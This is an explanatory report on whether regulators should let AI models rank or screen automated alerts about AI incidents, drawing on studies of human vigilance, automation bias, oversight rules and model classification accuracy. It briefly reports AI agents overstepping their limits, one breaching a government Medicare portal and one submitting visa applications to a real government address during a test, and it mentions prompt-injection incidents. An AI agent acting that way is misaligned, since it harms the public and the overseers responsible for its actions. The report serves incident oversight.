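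Australia is moving towards several of these measures. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and describes another on legal protection for people who report incidents and near-misses. Ministers went further, saying that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The recommendations create no rule and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

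More staff is the simplest part of the alternative but the hardest to get. A national agency that treats AI incidents as a priority can afford fourteen readers, but no agency will hire 1,400, so the other measures have to keep the volume of alerts down.

### Calls for human judgement in comparable work

In Pink Sheet's *AI and Adverse Events*, FDA officials say that causality assessment, the judgement of whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction, still requires human expertise. The FDA's Robert Ball also says AI is not yet ready to replace people working on individual safety reports. The officials made these remarks in 2024, when the FDA launched a programme of meetings with industry on new drug safety technology. The agency's descriptions of the AI tools it has introduced since then do not mention causality assessment.

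The FDA officials' advice supports having people decide what an alert means. It gives weaker support to having them read every alert first, because experts assess causality after a report reaches them. An agency could follow the advice and still let a model choose which alerts the experts see.

Civil-liberties groups have criticised the use of AI in work closer to triage. The US Department of Homeland Security, which received more than a million public-records requests in the 2025 fiscal year, plans to use AI to find and redact sensitive content in the records requested. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union accepts that AI might help to find documents but says redaction is a legal question that AI isn't ready to decide. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that agencies already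 redact too much, and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. A triage model trained on an agency's old decisions could likewise learn to dismiss the same kinds of alerts that its staff dismissed.

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes an argument about accountability. One of the department's tools can learn from reviewers' decisions and then mark documents as relevant or irrelevant on its own. A privacy document describes this ability, but the department's public AI inventory lists the tool as a knowledge retrieval system. If a regulator described its triage model this vaguely, outsiders would not know that software was closing alerts.

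Kunkler also says that staff cuts limit how carefully officials can check an AI's work. More than 600 government information specialists have left since the start of the second Trump administration. This shortage is a good reason to distrust nominal human review of a model's output, but it would also make it even harder for people to read everything themselves.

### How often people miss rare targets

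The case for people as first readers depends on their recognising a serious alert when they open it, and experiments on visual search give reasons to doubt that they will. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this fourfold rise and notes that later experiments with simpler images produced similar results.

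Experts make the same kind of error in real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, half of them with cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% in the session. Because the images were identical, differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

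People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. Those who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, according to research reviewed in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. They can also fall into a habit of pressing the "nothing here" button. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

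Telling people to slow down doesn't fix the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

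These experiments used images, so their percentages don't apply directly to written alerts. A reader with ten minutes and forty lines of log has more time to think than a volunteer who looks at a picture for a few seconds, and an alert may include an explicit description of what went wrong. But one important line can be hard to spot among many routine ones, and a reader can skim, lose focus or click "no concern" out of habit. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* observes that older studies of attention used signals that vanished quickly, whereas screening images stay in view until the reader moves on. Written alerts also stay in view, so they are more like the mammograms in this respect.

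Even a modest effect would change the comparison with screening. If the hypothetical agency's readers missed 30% of the serious alerts they opened, reading all 10,000 alerts would find 35 of the 50 serious ones. The model forwards 45 of the 50, in a pile where about one in ten alerts is serious. If readers missed 16% of those 45, they would find 38, slightly more than by reading everything. If they missed only 5% in either case, reading everything would find more, about 47 compared with 43. An agency would have to measure how often its own readers miss serious alerts to know which case is closer to its own.

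### Deference to automated advice

People tend to rely on a computer's advice even when they could see for themselves that it is wrong, so an agency may not get the benefits of both human and model review by having people read every alert with the model's verdict beside it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually announced important events. When the aid missed an event that the instruments plainly showed, these students responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

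Professionals defer to AI suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly.

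The flight task is the closer parallel to a missed alert, because the error occurred when the aid gave no warning. A reader who sees "nothing of concern" at the top of an alert has even more reason to move on than one who sees no warning. Neither experiment involved reading reports, and a "cannot tell" label might cause less deference than a confident one. The safest arrangement is to hide the model's verdict until the reader has recorded a judgement. The agency then gets an independent second opinion but saves no reading time.

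## The case for models that rank alerts but never close them

A compromise between these two positions is to let a model group, summarise and rank alerts, but to close an alert only after a person has read it. People still read the alerts most likely to be serious first, and a model's mistake leaves an alert far down the list instead of removing it. NCMEC does something similar when it marks a CyberTipline report as informational but leaves it visible to police. No agency seems to have adopted this rule for AI alerts, though several bodies have set or recommended limits that resemble parts of it.

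### From arrival to decision

Suppose the hypothetical agency can read 600 of its 10,000 monthly alerts, which takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. It might divide its readings like this:

| Why a person reads the alert | Alerts a month | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule sent it to the duty officer | 50 | 8 hours |
| The model answered "cannot tell" | 40 | 7 hours |
| The model ranked it near the top | 450 | 75 hours |
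| Software drew it at random from the rest | 60 | 10 hours |

The fixed rules come first, and ordinary software can apply them. It checks the fields that the sender filled in and forwards every alert that mentions, for example, a death, disrupted infrastructure or contact with a government system. The rule on government systems would have caught all twenty visa applications and, if OpenAI had reported it on a form, the Medicare portal breach. The model can add alerts to this group but can't remove any. The rules have to be narrow, because one that matched 3% of all alerts would account for half of the alerts that the agency has time to read.

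The model then ranks the remaining alerts. The 450 places near the top are enough for all 443 alerts that the model would have flagged if it were used as a screener. Since alerts arrive every day, the agency has to keep unread ones in the same list as new ones. Otherwise it would read a trivial alert that arrived on a quiet Sunday instead of a more serious one that ranked just too low to be read on a busy Tuesday.

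Software draws the random alerts from everything below the cut, mainly so that the agency can estimate how many serious alerts the model ranks too low. Readers shouldn't know which alerts were drawn at random. The agency has to hide the model's scores and summaries and also shuffle each day's selection, because an alert's position in the list would otherwise reveal how the model ranked it. Alerts covered by the fixed rules would skip the shuffle because they can't wait.

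A model that can answer "cannot tell" is useful only if it gives that answer in the right cases. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on whether Minnesota's rules required a hospital to report the incidents described in synthetic reports. In 257 cases the facts were complete but the rules did not cover the event or were contradictory, so the correct answer was "uncertain". GPT-5.5 gave that answer in 66.5% of these cases and GPT-5 in only 7.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on complete reports with a clear answer (97.8% and 97.0%). An agency would therefore have to test whether a model abstains when it should, separately from its accuracy on clear cases.

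Most of the wrong answers in the uncertain cases were "reportable", which adds reading time but doesn't hide any cases. But GPT-5 seems to have called about a fifth of these cases non-reportable, and a triage model that did the same would put ambiguous alerts near the bottom of the list. Han and colleagues also left a decisive fact out of each of 1,362 reports and let the models ask for it. GPT-5.5 asked no questions for 16% of them. An alert with only forty lines of log will often lack such a fact.

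The reader dismisses the alert, asks the sender for more information or escalates it. The agency logs the decision and the reasons for it, along with the alert's score and rank and the version of the model that assigned them. The version matters because an update could move the same alert from 200th place to 2,000th. If the agency later learns that one version ranked alerts about a certain fault too low, it can find every alert that version scored and rank them again.

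### What existing rules require

The closest American rule is Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office that binds executive agencies, including independent regulators. When an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect health, safety or critical infrastructure, among other things, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

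Whether these duties would cover a model that only ranks alerts is debatable. An agency could argue that its readers make the decisions, which is true of the 600 alerts they open. But the ranking is the main reason nobody acted on the other 9,400. If leaving an alert unread counts as a decision, the ranking looks very much like a principal basis for it. Having human readers doesn't settle the question, because under the memorandum a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

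Even if the duties apply, none of Vought's seven minimum practices requires that only a person close a file. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. The intelligence community is also exempt, and it includes the NSA, one of the two agencies that invite companies to share near-misses. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone whose tip went unread could not use it to make an agency read the tip.

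Agencies may also apply the high-impact label sparingly. According to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, gave the label to only a few of its AI uses in 2025, a decision that advocates and researchers have questioned. More than half of the department's uses were pilots or not yet deployed. Its civil rights office gave staff shortages as the reason for two pilots. A regulator could also introduce a triage model as a pilot to address a staff shortage, with few of these protections at first.

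In drug safety, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) published detailed, non-binding guidance, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, in December 2025. CIOMS's working group on AI included regulators, companies and academics. The guidance recommends some human oversight of every system, and a risk assessment to justify any process that runs without it. This is weaker than a ban on closing alerts, because CIOMS accepts systems that decide by themselves while people check the results, and it allows an organisation to reduce those checks as its confidence in the system grows.

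Parts of the guidance fit the ranking workflow well. A model can pass the cases it handles poorly to a specialist, and after any change to the system, staff should focus their checks on what changed. The Swedish Medical Products Agency already uses automated triage of individual drug reports. If a model is found to have missed serious cases, one remedy CIOMS suggests is for people to review everything the model labelled non-serious until they understand the fault. At the hypothetical agency, this would mean reading more than 9,000 extra alerts a month. An agency with one reader would need to borrow about 13 more at short notice to follow this advice.

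The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper on AI, which CIOMS summarises, allows a more flexible approach in drug safety monitoring than in other areas, for example when companies use models to score the severity of reports. Companies remain responsible for validating and monitoring those models. The paper is not law, and this part covers companies' systems, not the agency's own handling of reports. The UK's medicines regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts issued principles on machine learning in 2021, but these cover the development of medical devices.

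Canada has a firmer rule for its own government. Departments must complete an impact assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about consultation and safeguards, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

### Alerts below the reading limit

A ban on closing alerts doesn't give staff more time to read them. If staff read 600 alerts a month, the other 9,400 would stay open but nobody would read them, including up to five of the 50 serious ones. The backlog would pass 110,000 alerts within a year. A screening model with the same accuracy would close 9,557 alerts a month and miss the same five, except for any that the fixed rules or the random draw caught.

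Ranking can also make a shortage of readers harder to see. If the number of alerts doubled to 20,000, with 100 serious ones, the model would flag 886, of which 90 would be serious. If staff used all 600 readings on flagged alerts, and the model could not tell which of those were the worst, they would read about 61 of the serious ones. An agency that used the model for screening would be just as short of readers, but it would see 286 flagged alerts overdue. A plain ranked list does not show which of the unread alerts the model would have flagged. The agency can fix this by marking the flagging threshold in the list and reporting each month how many alerts above it nobody read.

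Leaving alerts open has an advantage if the software keeps ranking them. An alert about May's visa application might have started in 3,000th place, and the software could have moved it up when the August alerts arrived, without adding to anyone's reading time. A screening agency could get the same benefit, but only if it kept its closed alerts and compared them with new ones.

Supporters of ranking could propose several ways to deal with the unread alerts. Their costs at the hypothetical agency differ enormously:

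| Measure | Staff time a month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read 60 low-ranked alerts at random | 10 of the existing 100 hours | Every low-ranked alert has about a 0.6% chance of a reading each month |
| Read three alerts from each of 200 clusters and dismiss the rest together | 100 extra hours | A person checks every cluster but not every alert |
| Set an expiry date by which a person must read each alert in full | 1,567 extra hours | Staff read everything |
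| Set an expiry date by which a person must spend a minute on each alert's summary | 157 extra hours | Staff see a summary of everything |

The random share displaces little useful work because its 60 readings mostly replace readings of alerts just below the model's threshold, few of which are likely to be serious. But it catches very few of the serious alerts that the model misses. If the model ranks five serious alerts too low each month, staff will find one about every two and a half years. To find one a month on average, they would have to read around 1,900 random alerts a month, which would take more than 300 hours.

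Batch review works best when one oversensitive monitor has sent hundreds of nearly identical alerts. The example assumes that the 9,400 alerts fall into 200 clusters averaging 47 alerts each. A reader who opens three alerts in an average cluster and dismisses the rest still closes 44 unread. If one of the 47 describes a new fault, three random picks will include it 6% of the time. Choosing the alerts whose embeddings differ most from the rest of the cluster should improve the odds, but the agency would have to test by how much.

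An expiry date means the agency must decide what to do with every alert within a set period, perhaps 30 days. If each decision requires a full reading, the agency might as well have people read everything first. If staff instead spend a minute on a summary of each alert, the agency needs little more than one extra reader. But that person would approve thousands of summaries in a row, almost all of them about harmless events, and people are bad at spotting rare targets in those conditions. The summary could also leave out the line that mattered, since it was probably written by the same model that ranked the alert too low.

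The agency could instead let unread alerts lapse on their expiry date and have a named official sign for the monthly total, which takes a few minutes. Letting alerts lapse effectively closes them, but this way someone is accountable for how many. The official could also weigh that number against the cost of more staff, since each additional reader would reduce it by up to 720 alerts a month.

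## How accurately models classify and group incident reports

The hypothetical agency's triage model flags 90% of serious alerts and 4% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and no published study seems to have measured either on automated alerts about AI systems. Researchers have tested models on written accounts of AI incidents, software flaws and hospital errors. Accuracy in these tests varies so much between categories and between sources of reports that an agency can't apply a rate from any of them to its own alerts.

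### From written instructions to a label

A language model can classify a report without having seen any labelled examples. The operator sends it the report with instructions that list and define the categories and specify the answer's format. The model then generates its answer, including the label, one word or part of a word at a time, using all the preceding text to calculate how likely each possible continuation is. A vague definition or an odd phrase in the report can change the label, because the model doesn't apply the definitions as fixed rules the way ordinary software would. The label can also change between runs, because most systems choose among the likely continuations partly at random.

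The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses an AI model to classify the contents of the AI Incident Database. The tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), calls the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of those harms in ten categories, from physical harm to privacy infringement. The second call receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The disadvantage is that a harm missed in the first call can't be rated in the second.

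Mylius checked a few of the results and found that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Errors were more common for harms that require interpreting the text than for countable harms. The largest errors sometimes came from sparse or inconsistent reports, so models may also misjudge alerts that consist of forty lines of log.

### How often experts agree

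A test of accuracy needs correct answers, and experts often disagree about what they are. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of reports to which two people give the same label, but this is misleading when one label is very common. If two readers each picked 0.5% of alerts at random and called them serious, they would agree on 99% of all alerts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

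A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Because kappa corrects for chance, it can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether the counsellor's replies in 100 mental health dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39, because chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly two-thirds or more.

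Severity levels have an order, so confusing level 1 with level 4 is a worse error than confusing it with level 2. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings: 1 for a difference of one level, 4 for two levels, and 9 for three.

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

If two readers' ratings have an average penalty of 0.8, and pairing their ratings at random would give an average penalty of 2, weighted kappa is 0.6. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair agreement and those from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

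Experts may agree on which kinds of harm are worse even when they can't agree on a score. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models can harm disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. But their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so a rule that escalated everything rated 3 or higher would have depended heavily on who did the rating. This is a modest argument for asking a model to rank alerts instead of scoring each one, since the raters agreed only on the order of whole categories and an agency has to rank individual alerts.

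Some disagreements about how to classify a report come from differing definitions, so more careful reading or a better model won't resolve them. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions of an AI incident include potential harm that never occurred and others exclude it. An alert about an agent that a safeguard stopped in time would count as an incident under only some of these definitions.

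### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of the tracker's classifications. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database under five taxonomies, or sets of categories. They followed the same instructions as the models and used only the reports. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating, and the tracker's team compared the labels from eight models with the agreed ones.

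The team chose one incident from each of seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common areas. The number of ratings differs between taxonomies because some required several ratings per incident.

| Taxonomy | What the rating describes | Ratings | Models' results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each of ten types of harm was | 100 | Several models reached the level of agreement between the experts (weighted kappa 0.31) |
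| EU AI Act risk level | The system's risk tier under the Act | 10 | Much worse than the experts' 0.56; four models scored below chance |
| Cause | Including the stage at which the harm arose and whether it was intentional | 30 | All eight models exceeded the experts' agreement |
| Domain | One of seven areas of risk | 10 | Most models were close to the experts' agreement |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower areas | 10 | Models that fell short did so by about one incident |

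Several models "reached the human baseline" on harm severity, the rating that matters most for triage, but that baseline was low. The experts showed only fair agreement with one another on severity. The total penalty for their disagreements was 69% of what pairing their ratings at random would have produced.

The four models that scored below chance on the EU risk level were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. The team thinks the models had trouble telling the definitions of the levels apart. Across all models and versions of the instructions, 57% of the errors put the risk too low and 43% put it too high. A European agency would need the correct risk level because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and a wrong level could send a report to the wrong office.

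To improve the results, the team had Opus 4.6 examine the models' explanations for their ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every taxonomy. But the team tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents whose errors had prompted them, so some improvement was likely whether or not they help with new incidents. The team plans a larger study and will set aside some reviewed incidents to check for this.

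Ten incidents are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model matched the consensus on eight of the ten, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. The team treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The comparison also favours the models because the consensus comes from the reviewers' own judgements. Suppose the two reviewers agree on seven of ten incidents and each wins the argument on about half of the rest. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight or nine incidents. A model that matches it on seven has reached "the agreement between experts" but has done worse than either of them. The tracker's website makes the same comparison in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, which describes the tool's agreement with the consensus as comparable to that between two experts. A fairer test would compare how often the model and each reviewer agree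 with the consensus of a separate panel.

The pilot's results on consistency are easier to use. The team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. If an agency used a model this inconsistent, an alert's place in the queue would depend partly on chance. Running the model several times and combining the answers would help, but it would cost more. Opus 4.6 is now several versions behind Anthropic's newest models, so the pilot is more useful as a guide to testing triage models than to choosing one.

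### Accuracy by category

A much larger test produced very uneven results. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, examined whether a well-known ranking of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such rankings for software developers, matched the record of actual incidents. They had three language models independently assign each incident to one of 20 categories or mark it as out of scope, producing 6,639 labelled incidents. The models were Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, all of which have newer successors. A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 of these incidents, and further checks covered 323 of the models' labels.

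When the models classified an incident as prompt injection, they were right 93% of the time. Their precision was 13% for the narrow category of weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings. It was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions, which the models confused with prompt injection. Many incidents involve both, because an attacker who can see a system's hidden instructions can write a better injection.

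An agency that knew only its model's average precision would not know that most of the reports placed in some categories didn't belong there. The average is especially likely to hide such errors for new kinds of failure, because these tend to start as small categories next to large, familiar ones.

Most of the incidents came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, whose short, technical entries resemble alerts more than news articles do. All 323 checks covered entries from these databases. The reviewer labelled each incident before seeing the models' votes but made the final decision after seeing them, so the votes may have influenced some decisions and made the models look more accurate than they were.

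Lambros and Wilson also tried the models on 46 incidents involving AI agents, which other OWASP members had collected and labelled. The models reproduced only 26% of those labels, though the sample is small and the people who labelled it may have understood the categories differently. Of the tests in these studies, this one is the closest in subject matter to AI alerts.

Lambros and Wilson sorted the incidents by whether all three models agreed on a label, two agreed or none did, and treated the level of agreement as a sign of how reliable the label was. A triage desk could do the same and have people read the alerts on which the models disagree. This won't catch an alert that all three models mislabel in the same way.

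### Whether a report answers a specific question

An agency may want to know something narrower than an alert's category, such as whether it involves a particular kind of system and a particular harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on two such questions, one about injury and property damage involving self-driving vehicles and one about chatbots. For each incident, the model judged separately whether the subject and the harmful event matched those in the question. It could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and was told to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. This is a sensible default for triage too, because it avoids ruling out doubtful cases.

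Three people rated a sample of the incidents on the vehicle question, and four on the chatbot question. Mengesha and colleagues treated the model as one more rater and compared the average kappa between the model and each person with the average kappa between pairs of people. This avoids the bias in the MIT comparison.

| Question | Decision | Kappa between model and people | Kappa between people |
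|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Subject matches | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles | Harmful event matches | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Vehicles | Both match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots | Subject matches | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots | Harmful event matches | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots | Both match | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The model did well on the combined decision but was much worse than people at recognising the harmful event in the vehicle incidents. This weakness presumably doesn't show in the overall figure because the answer about harm doesn't affect the decision when the subject is wrong. A triage model needs to be good at recognising harmful events, and an agency that checked only the final label could miss the problem.

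Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check. They ran it once, using only Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has long since replaced. They also suspect that one rater had seen the model's labels, because that rater agreed with it perfectly on the chatbot question.

Models can still label messier text accurately. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a language model assigned labels for AI-related harms to Reddit posts. Two researchers checked the 129 labels it had given to 60 posts and, after discussion, accepted 89.2% of them. Before the discussion, they had agreed on only 71.7% of the posts, partly because many posts were ambiguous. They checked only the labels the model had assigned, so the test measured precision but not recall, and even a serious harm that the model missed would not have lowered the score.

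### Reports that don't support an answer

Han and colleagues built PSEBench, the patient safety benchmark, in a way that lets it test whether a model admits uncertainty. They broke Minnesota's reporting rules into small specifications, each listing the conditions that determine one outcome. A language model then wrote hospital incidents to fit each specification, using real Japanese reports as a guide to style and detail, and other automated steps checked that no deciding fact had been lost or changed. This produced 5,074 cases with a known right answer. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of them and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

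Models with similar overall accuracy can make quite different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 65.4% of the uncertain cases as uncertain, almost as many as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 called nearly all of the others reportable. Gemini called 23.7% of the uncertain cases reportable, so it seems to have dismissed about 11% as non-reportable, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5. An agency that never lets a model close an alert could use either model. For an agency that uses a model for screening, the difference would matter more than Gemini's slightly higher accuracy across the whole benchmark (95.3% against 94.6%).

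Specialist training didn't help MedGemma, a medical model, which never answered "uncertain" in the uncertain cases and asked no questions in 99.7% of the cases with a missing fact. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training may reward confident answers to incomplete questions. The same could happen to a model that an agency trained on its own past decisions, if the files record what staff decided but not what they were unsure about.

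A model can also give the right answer but cite the wrong rules for it. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 94.6% of cases but scored only 74.3% (combining precision and recall) on citing the rules that justified the answer. Staff who check its answers using the reasons it gives would sometimes use the wrong rule. The test used synthetic reports, which have fewer abbreviations and errors and are less disordered than real ones, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

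### Matching reports to known incidents

Grouping works differently from classification because it needs no list of categories. Software turns each report into an embedding, and two reports are similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two embeddings, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. For the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A value close to 1 means the texts are very similar, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

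The software compares a new report with all the stored ones, finds the closest match and applies a similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a report whose closest match scores 0.91 joins that match's incident, and a report whose closest match scores 0.78 starts a new one. A threshold that is too high splits one event into several groups, making it look like several small problems, while one that is too low adds a new kind of event to an old group. Groups can also drift when the software compares each new alert with individual members, because every alert may resemble the one before it while the first and last have little in common.

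Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, studied the retrieval step using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They trained small, now fairly old embedding models on three-quarters of the reports and tested them on 475 others. The best model put the right incident among its first three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword search. When the model had only the reports' titles, its success rate fell to 77.2%.

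A score of 98.2% is excellent when a person picks from a short list of suggestions. Software that merges reports automatically can use only the first suggestion. The study's other ranking scores imply that this was right about 95% of the time, so the software would have assigned about one report in twenty to the wrong incident.

The test also did not include a threshold for classing a report as new, because every test report described an incident already in the database and the model only had to find it. Incidents had nearly five reports each on average, so the model had probably trained on other accounts of many of the same events. The study is good evidence that embeddings can match a report to an incident that already has several reports, but not that they can recognise the first report of a new incident.

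The model placed the right incident in its top three for 92.1% of the test reports after training on only 571 reports. That figure fell to 88.3% with 1,713 training reports and rose to 95.3% with 2,855, although Russo and colleagues say that performance improved consistently as they added more.

The OECD's public count, which is in regular use, can list one event more than once. Its software processes news in a four-day window, so articles that appear further apart can become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the count for cases in 2025 in which American users' conversations with chatbots had involved self-harm. It found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. A four-day window would also have separated the visa application in May from the nineteen in August.

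### Models in unfamiliar surroundings

Studies of how well a model separates serious reports from harmless ones often give the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen serious report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means every serious report outranks every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than random ordering. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of reports that are serious, so it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms staff will have to read.

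Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, trained models to find serious incident reports in radiation treatment for cancer. They had 7,094 reports from their own institution and 571 labelled reports from SAFRON, an international collection. They trained a support vector machine (an older statistical method, here based on word counts) and BlueBERT (a small language model trained on medical text). Much more capable models have since replaced both.

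| Training data | Model | AUROC at the home institution | AUROC on the international reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home reports | Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Home reports | BlueBERT | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Home reports, then international reports | BlueBERT | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The models did well on reports from the collection they were trained on but failed on the international reports. The test included only 115 international reports, so neither the 0.42 score nor the 0.56 score is clearly different from chance. The two collections differed in vocabulary, equipment and procedures. They also used different severity scales, which the researchers had to match by hand, so part of the failure may come from differences in what counted as serious. Further training on about 340 of the international reports solved most of the problem.

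On reports from their home department, the models' scores were close to those of people. The three models had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.85 on 59 reports that researchers had edited for clarity, and individual members of staff had a combined AUROC of 0.81 when measured against a committee's ratings. In an earlier study, staff in the department had shown only fair agreement with one another. Some reports also left out information that a reader needed. One recorded that staff had used the wrong headrest for one treatment session but gave neither the part of the body nor the number of sessions, so the incident's severity was unclear.

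Even the retrained model would screen alerts poorly for the hypothetical agency. When Beidler and colleagues set it to flag about half of the international reports, it caught 31 of the 39 serious ones and wrongly flagged 27 of the 76 others. At the same rates, the agency would catch about 40 of its 50 serious alerts a month but also flag around 3,500 harmless ones. Precision would be about 1%, and the agency would need five people to read the flagged alerts. At a stricter setting, the model caught 18 of the 39 serious reports and wrongly flagged only 5 of the others. The agency would then have about 680 flagged alerts to read each month but would catch only 23 of the 50 serious ones.

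A current language model given written instructions might work better at a new institution, because it doesn't learn to rate severity from one hospital's files. Beidler and colleagues didn't test this. In the MIT pilot, several recent models misapplied the EU risk levels even when given the definitions, which is some reason for caution.

### From finished reports to raw alerts

Nearly all of these tests used accounts people wrote after learning what had happened, or synthetic versions of such accounts. A news article about an AI incident usually states the harm in its first few lines, and a journalist wrote it because they thought the event mattered. An automated alert includes neither a statement of the harm nor a person's judgement that the event mattered. The log of the visa application in May would have shown a form submitted to an address outside the test, and the model would have had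 to infer that the address was real, that it belonged to a government and that this was serious.

Public incidents may also be easier for language models to assess than private ones. Many articles in the AI Incident Database were online before developers trained the models in these tests, so a model may have already processed several accounts of the incident it is assessing. It would not have processed any accounts of last night's test run before receiving an alert about it. Telling a model to use only the supplied report doesn't remove what it learned in training.

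Shared template text could cause grouping errors that the matching study could not have revealed. Alerts from one company's monitoring software would share most of their wording, so two alerts about unrelated faults could have more similar embeddings than two alerts from different companies about the same fault. An agency could reduce this problem by removing the template text or by computing the embedding from a few extracted fields, such as the rule that fired, the tool the agent used and the type of system it reached. The agency would still have to choose a similarity threshold using its own alerts, including some about events that were new when the alerts arrived.

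Some of the results should carry over better to automated alerts. Matching was slightly more accurate for shorter descriptions than for longer ones, so short alerts may not be a problem if they include the facts that distinguish one event from another. Matching was poor with titles alone, which lack those facts. Models also seem to classify technical text well when the categories are clear and distinct, as with prompt injection. A model could therefore be quite good at recognising an alert about a familiar fault but unreliable at judging how serious it is.

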